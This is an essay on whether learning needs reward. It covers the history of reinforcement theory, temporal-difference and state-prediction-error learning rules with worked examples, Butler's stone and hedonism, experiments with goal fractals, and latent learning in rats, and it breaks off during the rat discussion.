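# Whether Learning Requires a Reward System: Thinking and Scientific Inquiry Without Pleasure

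## What reward, pleasure and learning mean, and what is in dispute

Psychologists use the word "reward" for things, such as food, that make an animal repeat whatever it did to get them. Neuroscientists use "reward system" for the brain circuits that respond to such things and change later behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods, the reward is a numerical score that a program learns to raise by trial and error. According to many theories, reward drives learning in animals, people and machines. The opposing view is that much learning happens without reward, and that people think and investigate with no prospect of pleasure.

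An everyday example illustrates the opposing argument. A woman spends three weekends working out why her cellar floods. She doesn't expect to enjoy it, and mostly she doesn't. She learns where the pipes run, how long the ground takes to drain after rain, and how to read a plumbing diagram. On the last Sunday she finds the cracked joint and feels satisfied. Nearly all the learning came before the satisfaction, and she wouldn't have felt satisfied if she hadn't already wanted to find the leak (the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler made this point about desire in general). So the satisfaction seems to be a result of the inquiry and is unlikely to have driven it.

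Defenders of reward could reply that a stream of small, unnoticed signals in her brain may have marked each step as better or worse than expected. Or they could reply that Sunday's satisfaction did nothing for this inquiry but may make her quicker to start the next one. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* defends a similar view, that pleasure helps people learn which outcomes deserve to become goals, even though it is not normally what they act for. Both replies fit everything in the cellar story, which suggests that the two sides mean different things by "reward".

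### Four things called reward

The word "reward" can mean an object or event, such as a sausage. Schultz (2015) points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that no sense organ detects rewards as such, in the way the retina detects light, so researchers have to identify them by behaviour. A reward is then anything that makes an individual come back for more. This definition is useful in a laboratory, but it does little to settle whether learning needs reward, because it counts an object as a reward only if the object has brought someone back.

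*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) distinguishes a reward, such as food, from a reward signal, which is the number, or the activity of reward neurons, that a learner's own machinery produces in response. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic sits in the agent's environment and sends the agent a score at every step. Barto takes "agent" to mean only the part of an animal that does reward-based learning, so the critic can be outside the agent and still belong to the animal's own nervous system. No one else has to supply the score, and a woman alone in a cellar could be getting reward signals all day. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its present state with a goal it already holds. In such a machine the goal comes before the reward, much as it does in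 the cellar.

A reward signal is a number or neural event that scores what has happened and so changes what the learner will do in future, whether or not anyone feels it.

In ordinary speech, people treat the motive and the pleasant feeling as one thing. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes experiments that separate them. Rats, like human babies, make characteristic licking movements when they taste sugar, and researchers count these as a measure of "liking". When experimenters injected a drug that acts on opioid receptors into one spot in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain structure, the count doubled or tripled. The spot was about a cubic millimetre in size. At virtually every other site in the same structure, the drug made the rats eat just as much extra food but did not increase the licking. So an animal can want something more without enjoying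 it more. "Liking" is in quotation marks because people can show measurable liking reactions without any conscious pleasure, for instance to a smiling face that appears too briefly for them to notice. The licking is therefore at best indirect evidence of what a rat feels.

### How reward came to seem necessary

The idea that learning depends on reward owes much to Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Thorndike's law of effect holds that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. He wrote that a cat would soon form the habit of turning a button if this opened its box after one second, but almost certainly never would if the door took five hundred seconds. He rejected the doctrine that needing a certain behaviour helps to produce it, and argued that "the laws of exercise and effect account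 for all learning", including imitation and reasoning.

Thorndike's law of exercise held that repetition alone strengthens a connection, even where reward and punishment play no part, so in 1911 he did not quite make all learning depend on reward. He also defined a "satisfying" state of affairs without reference to feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. Retellings tend to drop both details. In Thorndike's account, the animal learns without coming to expect anything. The psychologist Eliot Hearst describes the process Thorndike had in mind as automatic, mechanical and, in people, often unconscious.

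Clark Hull (1949), in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, tied reinforcement to the body's needs. Hull proposed that a stimulus becomes more likely to evoke a response when the two occur together close to a drop in the nervous activity characteristic of a need, such as hunger. The habit strengthens with each reinforcement, up to a ceiling. Hull added that a neutral stimulus repeatedly paired with reinforcement becomes able to reinforce behaviour itself, which probably made the theory seem inescapable. Being paid reduces no bodily need at the time, for example, but money has been paired with food. Given enough pairings of this kind, a Hullian could find a reward behind nearly any behaviour. The theory had trouble with behaviour that lacked such a history. As Barto recounts, rhesus monkeys learned over many hours to undo a complicated mechanical latch without receiving food or water for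 it, and some psychologists responded by adding a "manipulation drive" to the list of needs.

### Learning what to do and learning how the world is

The woman in the cellar learned some facts about pipes. She may also have picked up a habit, such as checking the outside drain first. Reinforcement learning has separate mathematics for these two kinds of learning, and reward appears only in the mathematics for habits.

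For learning what to do, the basic quantity is value, the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation or action. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates the difference between value and reward with coffee: drinking it is rewarding, while grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, yet grinding has value because it leads to the drinking. The temporal-difference rule is a standard way to learn values:

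δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the present situation, s′ the next one, r the reward that arrives in between, and V the learner's current estimate of value. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. δ is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected before. Haas illustrates this kind of learning with a weather forecast. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

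Take a sound and then food, with r = 1, α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. The trial ends after the food, so nothing further is expected and V(s′) = 0. The sound starts with a value of 0. On the first trial δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the sound rises to 0.1. On the second, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value rises by 0.09 to 0.19. The error shrinks as the food becomes less of a surprise. If the food failed to come on a third trial, δ would be −0.19 and the value would fall. (Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, has a human version: a man buys the chocolate bar of his childhood, mouth watering, and finds it much too sweet.)

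If a light comes before the sound, the step from light to sound on the second trial brings no food, but the sound already has a value of 0.1, so δ = 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 and the light's value rises to 0.01. The light has gained value even though food never directly followed it, which is roughly what Hull wanted from secondary reinforcement. To choose what to do, the learner keeps a value for each action in each situation, updates it in the same way, and favours the actions with high values.

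Learning how the world is can run on a different error. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, write T(s, a, s′) for a learner's estimate of the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. When s′ actually happens, the learner computes

δ = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

T(s, a, s′) ← T(s, a, s′) + ηδ

and multiplies the estimates for everything that did not happen by 1 − η, so that the probabilities still add up to one. This δ is the state prediction error. The learning rate η does the same job as α, and the equations contain no r anywhere.

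Suppose the animal starts with even odds on whether food or nothing will follow the sound, and η = 0.1 (there is no action to take, so a drops out). When food comes, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the estimate for food rises to 0.55. When food comes again, the error is 0.45, and the estimate rises to 0.595. We can then run both rules again with the food replaced by a blank card that the animal doesn't care about.

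| What the learner estimates | Error, trial 1 | Estimate after trial 1 | Error, trial 2 | Estimate after trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the sound, food follows | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Value of the sound, card follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of food after the sound | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.595 |
| Probability of the card after the sound | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.595 |

A learner that had only the temporal-difference rule would never learn anything about the card, while a learner with the other rule would learn about it at the same rate as it learns about food.

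People seem to have something like both. Gläscher and colleagues put 18 volunteers in a brain scanner and led them through a branching sequence of abstract pictures, with two left-or-right button presses per trial. For the first 80 trials the experimenters dictated every press and paid nothing, a design that follows Edward Tolman's experiments on unrewarded rats. The volunteers then learned which final pictures were worth 0, 10 or 25 cents, and then chose freely. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 picked the better button. A learner with only reward prediction errors would have been guessing, because its error had been zero throughout the unpaid session.

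Thirteen out of 18 is thin evidence taken alone; it only just passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. A further analysis is more convincing. The researchers refitted their model of the volunteers' later choices 1,000 times, each time shuffling the order of the unpaid trials, and 99.6% of the shuffled versions fitted worse than the true order did. The choices carried traces of the particular sequence each person had seen. In the scans, activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex rose and fell with the state prediction error, even in the unpaid session, while activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives heavy dopamine input, followed the reward prediction error. (The researchers could not fully rule out that the cortical signal reflects attention.)

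Barto warns against confusing learning from surprise with being motivated by it. Many learning algorithms adjust whenever experience differs from expectation, but that is different from surprise motivating an animal to look for more. This distinction counts against the possible objection that reward was present all along because surprise is itself rewarding.

The model does use reward when it chooses. To decide between left and right, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by what the outcome is worth and adds up the results for each button. Even a perfect map of the pictures is not enough to choose a button without knowing what each picture is worth. Choosing requires some way to rank the outcomes, and whether this must be a reward signal or could simply be a goal is a much harder question than whether the map needed a reward signal.

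### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Learning requires reward" can therefore mean at least four things:

1. All learning needs a reward signal.
2. Learning what to do needs a reward signal.
3. Sustained inquiry needs expected pleasure.
4. Learning must be felt: nothing learns without some conscious experience, such as pleasure at success.

Broad definitions would make some of these claims true automatically, so they are worth avoiding. If every error signal counts as a reward signal, then anything that learns from its mistakes learns from reward, and no experiment could show otherwise. Likewise, if "pleasure" just means reaching a goal, then everyone who pursues a goal is pursuing pleasure, including people who feel none.

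Only one of the claims follows from another. If all learning needs a reward signal, then learning what to do needs one too. The reverse does not hold, because an animal could build its map of a maze from state prediction errors alone and still be unable to form habits without food.

The claim about inquiry is also independent of the claims about signals. An apprentice might learn what to do by copying, without any reward signal, and still drop every investigation once it no longer seemed likely to be fun. The woman in the cellar might have been guided at every step by reward signals she didn't notice, even though she expected no pleasure from any of it.

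Whether learning must be felt is a separate question. A pocket calculator can run the temporal-difference rule, using a reward signal on each trial to raise its estimate for the sound from 0 to 0.1 to 0.19, and it would presumably feel nothing. One can also imagine a creature that learns only while it is conscious, but whose experience is entirely neutral and whose learning uses state prediction errors. Its learning would always be felt, but would involve neither pleasure nor a reward signal.

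## Whether satisfaction comes from reaching a goal already held

The woman in the cellar felt satisfied when she found the cracked joint because she had been looking for it. A neighbour who glanced at the same joint would have felt little. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, based an argument on this kind of difference in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*, from the 1720s. Most readers think he was arguing against psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist can agree that the woman wanted to find the leak, but will add that she wanted this only for the pleasure or relief she expected from it. If that is true of everyone, nobody keeps up an inquiry without expecting to feel better for it.

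### Butler's stone

Butler asks why people get more pleasure "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone". His answer is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument as one premise and one conclusion:

1. Some external things please us because we already wanted them and then got them, and they could not have pleased us otherwise.
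2. Therefore we sometimes want external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring.

Here "external" loosely means anything except one's own pleasure, so sleep and knowing why a cellar floods both count as external.

The word "some" corrects Butler, who wrote as though all pleasure worked this way. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought this was an overstatement, since he experienced many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell with no perceptible link to any earlier desire. He even found it conceivable that all our most basic desires aim at such pleasures. So the premise cannot show, just from what pleasure is, that people must first want things other than pleasure.

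Sidgwick still believed Butler's conclusion, based on his own experience. He wrote that hunger is a direct impulse to eat, and that the desire for the pleasure of eating is a separate one that may or may not accompany it. Introspection is weak evidence about how a mind works, but he also pointed to behaviour. A gourmand will do things to sharpen his hunger, or hold back from eating to make the meal last, and hunger alone would not lead anyone to do either. He replied similarly to the suggestion that hunger is just a pain we want to stop. Someone who wants to be rid of a painful desire may try to suppress it, but a hungry person looks for food.

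He also pointed out that John Stuart Mill made hedonism true by definition by writing that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact.

Sidgwick's most useful examples are games and research. He observed that before a game, an ordinary player has no desire for victory and may find it hard to imagine caring about it. The player sits down for the excitement, but the contest produces a desire to win, and that desire makes winning pleasant. Similarly, a man who finds his life dull takes up scientific work to occupy himself. The work is irksome at first, but after a while, partly through his own effort and partly through sympathy with fellow workers, he comes to want the result. Both the pursuit and the prospect of success then become pleasant.

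Both sides can cite the bored man as evidence. He started because he expected to enjoy being occupied, as a hedonist would predict. But he desired the result before he felt the pleasure of success, so that pleasure can't have produced the desire. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) contains a hypothesis with the same structure, in which the brain first chooses a goal and then pursues it, and effectively values things differently in each phase. If so, the value that leads someone to start a project may differ from the value that leads them to take the next step.

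Sidgwick added that a man who keeps his own pleasure constantly in view never fully enjoys the chase. He thought the people who enjoy study most are those whose curiosity makes them forget themselves for a while. He called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. This is a problem for anyone who tries to live by calculating pleasures, but a determined hedonist could accept it and cultivate curiosity as a means to pleasure, as a gourmand cultivates hunger.

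### Wanting the food only as a means

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who coined the term "Butler's stone", objects that the argument is invalid because it overlooks the difference between pleasure and the expectation of pleasure. Suppose a man wants a meal because he expects to enjoy it, then eats it and enjoys it because he wanted it. Butler's premise is true of this man, since his pleasure came after the desire and depended on it, but he wanted the food only as a means to pleasure.

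Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, had tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that a good deed gratifies people only if they want to do it. Until they want to, he reasoned, they have no gratification to look forward to, so the prospect of it cannot create the desire. Tilley answers that even if gratification depends on desire, people can expect pleasure from something they don't yet want, because a trusted friend recommends it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed. Someone who has liked every crossword she ever tried can reasonably expect to like a new kind of puzzle before she wants to try it. That expectation may then create the desire that the pleasure depends on.

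Perhaps Butler was attacking a cruder opponent, who thinks that every desire is a desire for pleasure and that "I want a watch" means "I want the pleasure I connect with having a watch". Nilsson (2013), in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism*, argues that Butler does refute this view. Tilley disagrees, because such an opponent will read "we already wanted the food" as "we already wanted the pleasure of the food", and Butler's conclusion doesn't follow from that. Tilley's objection seems logically right, though few people would read the sentence that way.

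Nilsson also argues that the more plausible kind of hedonist will find it hard to explain why anyone comes to want a thing that they think offers nothing except the satisfaction of having wanted it. The hedonist can more easily explain why an employee wants the boss to be happy, since a happy boss brings other benefits. The woman with the leak doesn't raise the problem either, because a dry cellar is useful. A better example is someone who spends years on a question with no practical use. The hedonist's obvious reply is the same as for crosswords, that past questions were satisfying, so this one probably will be.

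Tilley accepts Sober's objection but thinks Butler's stone still blocks an inference that many people make from the fact that people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want. If Butler's premise is true, getting what you want pleases you whatever made you want it. The correlation between success and pleasure is then not evidence for the hedonist explanation, that people only want things they expect to enjoy and are good at predicting which things those are. Tilley does not claim that hedonism is false, and he assumes Butler's premise without defending it.

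This modest result applies directly to inquiry. Scientists often describe the joy of a discovery. If Butler's premise is true of discoveries, they would feel that joy because they wanted the answer, even if they were not working for the joy.

### What a desire is for and how it was learned

Suppose Butler is right about all of it, and the woman wanted to find the leak for its own sake. Her desire still has a history. Perhaps her father praised her as a child whenever she mended something, and the praise strengthened a habit of looking for causes until she no longer needed praise. Her desire now aims at finding the leak, and a reward signal helped to build it. Both statements can be true together because one describes the content of the desire and the other describes how it got there. (Whether a being that felt nothing could have desires at all is a separate question.)

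Even in its strongest form, Butler's argument would count only against the claim that sustained inquiry needs expected pleasure. Thorndike could have accepted it without changing the law of effect, because in his account the animal never acts to get a satisfaction it expects.

Butler's premise does suggest an experiment about learning. If satisfaction comes from getting what one wants, then an object that means nothing to people should work as a reward as soon as an experimenter gets them to want it. On Hull's theory, by contrast, a neutral object becomes a reward only after repeated pairing with things that already reinforce behaviour.

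### Pictures that become rewards

In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020), volunteers learned by trial and error which responses were correct. The feedback for success was numeric points in some trials and a fractal, an abstract computer-generated pattern, in others. The experimenters had just designated the fractal as the goal, and the volunteers saw it only once. People learned from the fractals, although less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals after both kinds of feedback in regions that receive or produce dopamine. The version published in 2022, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, suggests that the prefrontal cortex holds the goal in working memory and shapes how the reward circuits respond.

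Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, adapted the task to find out why people learned less well from fractals. Students worked with six pictures at a time, such as vegetables or famous monuments, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Each picture came up 13 or 14 times. In the "points" blocks, a correct key produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the "goals" blocks, each key press produced one of two fractals, which the experimenters had labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal" at the start of the trial. The labels were gone when the feedback appeared, so students had to remember which fractal was the goal.

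In one experiment, with 90 students in the analysis, the pair of fractals changed on every trial. The students chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 65% with fractals, where guessing would give 33%. In another, with 93 students, the pair stayed the same throughout, and they chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 76% with fractals. Most of the handicap with fractals seems to come from having to keep a new goal in mind. Failure to recognise the goal explains little of it, since the students also had to press a key to "collect" each success and rarely made mistakes.

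Molinaro and Collins modelled the learning with a rule that readers will recognise:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the learner's estimate of how good a key is for a given picture, and r is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This is the temporal-difference rule for a task in which nothing further follows the feedback. The researchers also tried a version that counted a goal fractal as some fraction of a point. That fraction averaged 0.71 in the experiment with changing fractals and 0.94 in the one with fixed fractals. The uncertainty around the second estimate included 1, so a fixed fractal may have been worth about as much as a point. Students in the fixed-fractal experiment still said that getting points felt slightly more rewarding than getting the goal fractal (3.60 against 3.41 on a five-point scale). *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports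 another task of this type, in which people again learned from goal images but learned better from points.

The students also came to prefer the goal fractal. They liked the two fixed fractals about equally before the experimenters assigned the labels, but at the end they rated the goal fractal 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale. This roughly fits Butler's view that wanting comes first and liking follows. Familiarity may explain part of the change, though, because students who got most answers right also saw the goal fractal more often.

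These results are difficult for Hull's theory to explain. A fractal that nobody had seen before the trial had never been paired with food, money or anything else, yet one sentence of instruction was enough to let people learn from it. But the results don't show that people can learn what to do without a reward signal. If the equation is a good description, people learned from a reward signal that the goal produced, which would make goals one source of such signals.

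Much of the learning may also have used no reward signal. Each picture had one correct key and the feedback was always accurate, so a student could remember that K was right for the carrot. Consistent with this, students who did better on a separate test of working memory had higher learning rates in the model. The best evidence for a reward signal is therefore the brain scans, and even those are slightly inconsistent. Molinaro and Collins report that the prediction-error signal after goal fractals was not statistically significant in one part of the striatum, although comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between fractals and points.

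Sober's objection applies in the laboratory too. The students took part for course credit. At first, they presumably wanted the goal fractal only because they wanted to do the task properly, and perhaps they wanted that for the credit or to avoid the discomfort of doing badly. The experiments show that an adopted goal can work as a reward immediately, but not whether some older reward led the students to adopt it.

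### Choosing the worst, and choosing too little

In most experiments on choice, people try to pick the option they like best. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated liking from the goal of the choice. They asked people to rate consumer products one at a time and then showed them sets of four. In some blocks people had to choose the product they liked best, and in others the one they liked least. The two main studies had 30 participants each.

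Earlier researchers had found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, and had attributed this to reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same thing when people chose the best product. But when people chose the worst, attractive sets slowed them down by almost as much as they had sped up choices of the best. How well the options fitted the current goal predicted speed, and once the researchers controlled for this, overall attractiveness had no further predictive value. The pattern held in a follow-up in which participants actually received one of the products.

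In one of the studies, participants made their choices in a scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists often treat as the brain's value network, tracked how much better the chosen product fitted the goal than the rejected ones did, not how much more rewarding it was. The same network responded to how attractive the whole set was, whatever the task, so ordinary liking was still present. Frömer and colleagues studied choices among things people had already evaluated, so their result provides little evidence about learning. But it does mean that activity in a "reward region" alone is poor evidence that someone is thinking about pleasure.

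Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed a much larger data set on learning, from an experiment that Bavard and colleagues had run with 800 people. Participants learned about pairs of abstract symbols. In each pair, the better symbol gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. The reward was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The experimenters then rearranged the pairs. In one new pair, one symbol had given 10 points 25% of the time and the other had given 1 point 75% of the time. The first was worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but people chose it only 42% of the time.

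Molinaro and Collins explain this by supposing that people had adopted the goal of picking the better symbol in each pair, and that reaching the goal was rewarding in itself. Their learner uses a mixture of two signals:

reward used for learning = ω × (goal signal) + (1 − ω) × (points)

The goal signal is 1 if the learner got the best available outcome and 0 if not. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the goal counts, and it averaged 0.56 across the 800 people. To show how this produces the mistake, we can divide the points by ten so that both signals run from 0 to 1, and assume for simplicity that the goal signal is 1 whenever a symbol gives points.

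| Symbol | Average points (divided by ten) | Average goal signal | Average mixture with ω = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 points a quarter of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pays 1 point three-quarters of the time | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A learner that used only the points would prefer the 10-point symbol. Adding the goal signal makes the 1-point symbol look nearly twice as good, because it usually beat the other symbol in its pair.

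Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve goals, is that people rescale each outcome according to the best and worst outcomes available at the time, so that 1 point out of a possible 1 feels like 10 points out of a possible 10. This also predicts the mistake. When Molinaro and Collins compared five models, the one with the goal signal best described 34% of participants, the largest share, compared with 19% for rescaling. But a model that best describes only a third of people is not a general theory of them. Their own preregistered experiment, a replication and a control version favoured the goal signal more clearly. Nobody asked the 800 people what their goals were, so the researchers inferred the goals in that data set from the choices.

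### Where value comes from

A programmer can use a game's score as the reward for a program that plays it. Animals encounter things such as sugar and water, but they receive no score. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argued that an animal tracks both its present state and the states it is trying to reach, along dimensions such as temperature or hunger. In their account, an outcome has value to the extent that it brings the animal closer to those states.

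Suppose a thirsty man needs three more units of water, and the value of a drink is how much closer it brings him to that target. A two-unit glass leaves him one unit short, so its value is 2. A second two-unit glass takes him one unit past the target. He is still one unit away from it, so the second glass has a value of 0. The water is the same in both glasses, so its value can't be a property of the water alone.

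This resembles Hull's idea that reinforcement comes from reducing a need, except that the desired state need not be bodily. Molinaro and Collins, who draw on this account, describe goals as representations of future states that a person is trying to bring about, and mention running a marathon and completing crosswords. A marathon suits the account because a runner knows how many miles remain. It is less clear how the account applies to the woman in the cellar, who did not know on her second weekend whether she was close to the answer. Some of her most useful discoveries showed that she had been looking in the wrong place.

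Another question is where the desired states come from. Evolution explains well enough why we desire water and a comfortable temperature, but not why we want to solve a crossword.

### The puzzle of reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) frames this question as what he calls the puzzle of reward. Reinforcement learning seems to describe people quite well, so something in people should serve as the reward. In the standard theory, reward is both the signal that updates the learner's values and what the learner tries to maximize. The signal has to be simple enough for a brain to produce without having learned how, but what people are trying to achieve is often complex. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who wants to prove the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers (8 is 3 + 5, for instance).

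One view is that reward is a set of innate signals triggered by food, sex and bodily harm, which gives the learning rule the signal it needs. But this implies that a mathematician working on a proof is really after food or sex, and that the proof is a roundabout way of getting it. De Font-Reaulx points out that this is an old objection to psychological hedonism. Also, if people are trying to maximise the signal itself, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. People tend to regard behaviour like that, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

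If reward is instead the achievement of whatever goals a person has acquired, then the mathematician is after the proof, as she would say herself, and the experiments with fractals show that achieving a goal can work as a reward. But this doesn't explain how she came to have the goal. No one is born wanting to prove the Goldbach conjecture, so she must have acquired the desire, and the natural explanation is that she learned it. In reinforcement learning, however, a learner needs something to optimise before it can learn what to do. If only goals can fill that role, she needed an earlier goal to learn this one, and a still earlier goal to learn that one. The series has to stop at goals nobody learned, and those look very much like the innate rewards this view was meant to replace.

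How serious the regress is depends on whether people acquire goals by optimising something. Many goals are steps towards older ones, and reasoning is enough to produce them. Someone who wants a dry cellar, for example, will want to find the leak. Goals that people want for their own sake are harder to explain, but a student might acquire one by copying a teacher's ambition, without optimising anything. This returns to the original dispute, over whether such copying is learning what to do without a reward signal or only learning with a hidden one, such as the teacher's approval. Engineers have to settle the same question when they program artificial agents to set their own goals.

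De Font-Reaulx's own solution is to separate what updates the learner's values from what the learner is trying to achieve. Simple, innate reward signals update the values. The learner is trying to achieve what he calls basic value, and the signals are evidence about it. He compares this with sight. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, the pleasant taste of a doughnut is evidence that doughnuts are worth having. Other evidence can outweigh this, such as a label saying that the doughnut contains 600 calories. The learner then wants it less, although no new reward signal has arrived. Pressing a button to produce the signal would not achieve basic value, just as painting a tree on one's glasses would not put a tree in front of them.

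The mathematics needs little change. If u is the basic value of an outcome and o is the signal it produces, the learner can run the temporal-difference rule with o in place of r. Under standard conditions, the estimates settle on the right values as long as o equals u on average. If a piece of cake has a basic value of 0.2 and successive pieces produce signals of 0.5, 0 and 0.1, the signals are noisy but their average is correct. If the signal responds to sugar while basic value depends on health, every piece might produce a signal of 1. The learner will settle on 1, and eating more cake will not correct the mistake.

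The proposal might explain how someone comes to work on the Goldbach conjecture. A girl enjoys some early puzzles, and the enjoyment counts as evidence that mathematics is worth doing. She later reasons that a famous conjecture is worth more than a textbook exercise. When she starts work on it, she isn't seeking enjoyment, and she may continue for years with very little, because a month without pleasure is only weak evidence that the problem is worthless. On this account, a reward signal helped teach her what to pursue, but she doesn't need to expect pleasure to keep pursuing it. Her reasoning about the conjecture also involved no new reward signal, so the account allows that people can learn some of what to do by inference.

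The account is weakest in its notion of basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and does not claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness, and says we could explain Kurt's psychology completely even if holiness did not exist. That is plausible as psychology, but the proof that the learner's estimates converge requires a correct answer for them to converge on, and so does the idea that sugar is misleading evidence. If nothing makes Kurt's estimates right or wrong, it is hard to say what his signals are evidence of. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also doubts that a person's values are simply the rewards or expected values in a reinforcement learning model.

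The calorie label raises a related difficulty, because it changes the desire of someone who already cares about health or weight but would mean nothing to a learner who had only ever responded to sugar. So besides the signals, the learner needs some unlearned assumptions about what counts as evidence of value. This requires less than an endless series of earlier goals, and vision also depends on some built-in assumptions about light. But de Font-Reaulx would still need to say which assumptions people are born with, and how they could lead a learner from sweetness and praise to valuing a theorem about prime numbers.

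## Rats and mice that learn without being rewarded

Nobody records all the rewards that help a girl become a mathematician, but an experimenter can control nearly every meal a laboratory rat eats. From the 1920s, psychologists used this control to test whether learning needs reward, by letting hungry rats run through a maze with no food at the end. According to Thorndike's theory, and later Hull's, these rats should have learned little about the route.

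### Food on the seventh day and on the eleventh

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze of six T-shaped junctions, each with one arm that led onward and one that was a blind alley. Some rats found food in the end box from the first day, while others found it empty for six days. Croake (1973) reports in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of these experiments, that the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had eaten there all along. Blodgett called this latent learning, which happens without reward and shows in behaviour only once there is a reason to use it.

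Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with one trial a day for 17 days. One group of rats always found food, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. The error curves, reproduced in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, show that the first group improved steadily and the second only a little. The third group improved sharply on day 12 and, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, did as well as the first group from then on.

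By day 12 the third group had eaten in the maze once and the first group eleven times. If each meal strengthens the right turns a little, one meal should have produced about one day's progress. The third group must have learned most of the route before they ate, so their earlier errors were a poor measure of what they knew. A rat with no reason to hurry may wander into a blind alley even if it knows the alley is blind.

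Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, use a reinforcement learning program to show how this could work. For each place s and action a, the program estimates M(s, a, x), which is how often it will visit any place x from then on, with later visits counting for less. After each step it updates the estimate:

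M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α[I(x) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

I(x) is 1 if the program is at x and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next place and action. This is the temporal-difference rule with "I am at x" in place of the reward. The program does this for every place and favours none of them, so the rule by itself gives no reason to go anywhere. To choose an action, the program multiplies the estimates by the reward R at each place and adds up the results:

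Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x)R(x)

Suppose the estimate for the end box is 0.8 after a left turn and 0.3 after a right turn. In an empty maze, the reward R is 0 everywhere, so both turns have a value of 0 and the program wanders. If it then finds a reward of 5 in the end box, the left turn is worth 4 and the right turn 1.5. This one discovery changes the value of every turn in the maze, which roughly matches the pattern in the error curves. In the simulations, programs that had explored for 50 trials with no reward learned the task faster than programs rewarded from the start.

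### Rewards the experimenters may have overlooked

Hull changed his theory in response to these experiments. He added a factor for incentive, so that food could bring out a habit that already existed. Philip Jensen, who compared the rival theories in his thesis *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), thought the psychologists Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale gave the most satisfactory explanation of this kind. On their account, the unfed rats formed a slightly stronger habit of taking the right path than of entering the blind alley. Finding food then multiplied the strength of both habits. If the strengths were 0.3 and 0.2, multiplying them by four would increase the difference from 0.1 to 0.4, and errors would drop abruptly.

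This explains the sudden drop without assuming that the rats had a map. But as Croake points out, Hull still needed some reward to create the habits, so his followers had to find one in an empty maze. One candidate was getting out of a blind alley. MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food in it, and the rats still came to avoid the blind alleys. Another candidate was the experimenter's hand, which lifted the rat out of the end box after each run.

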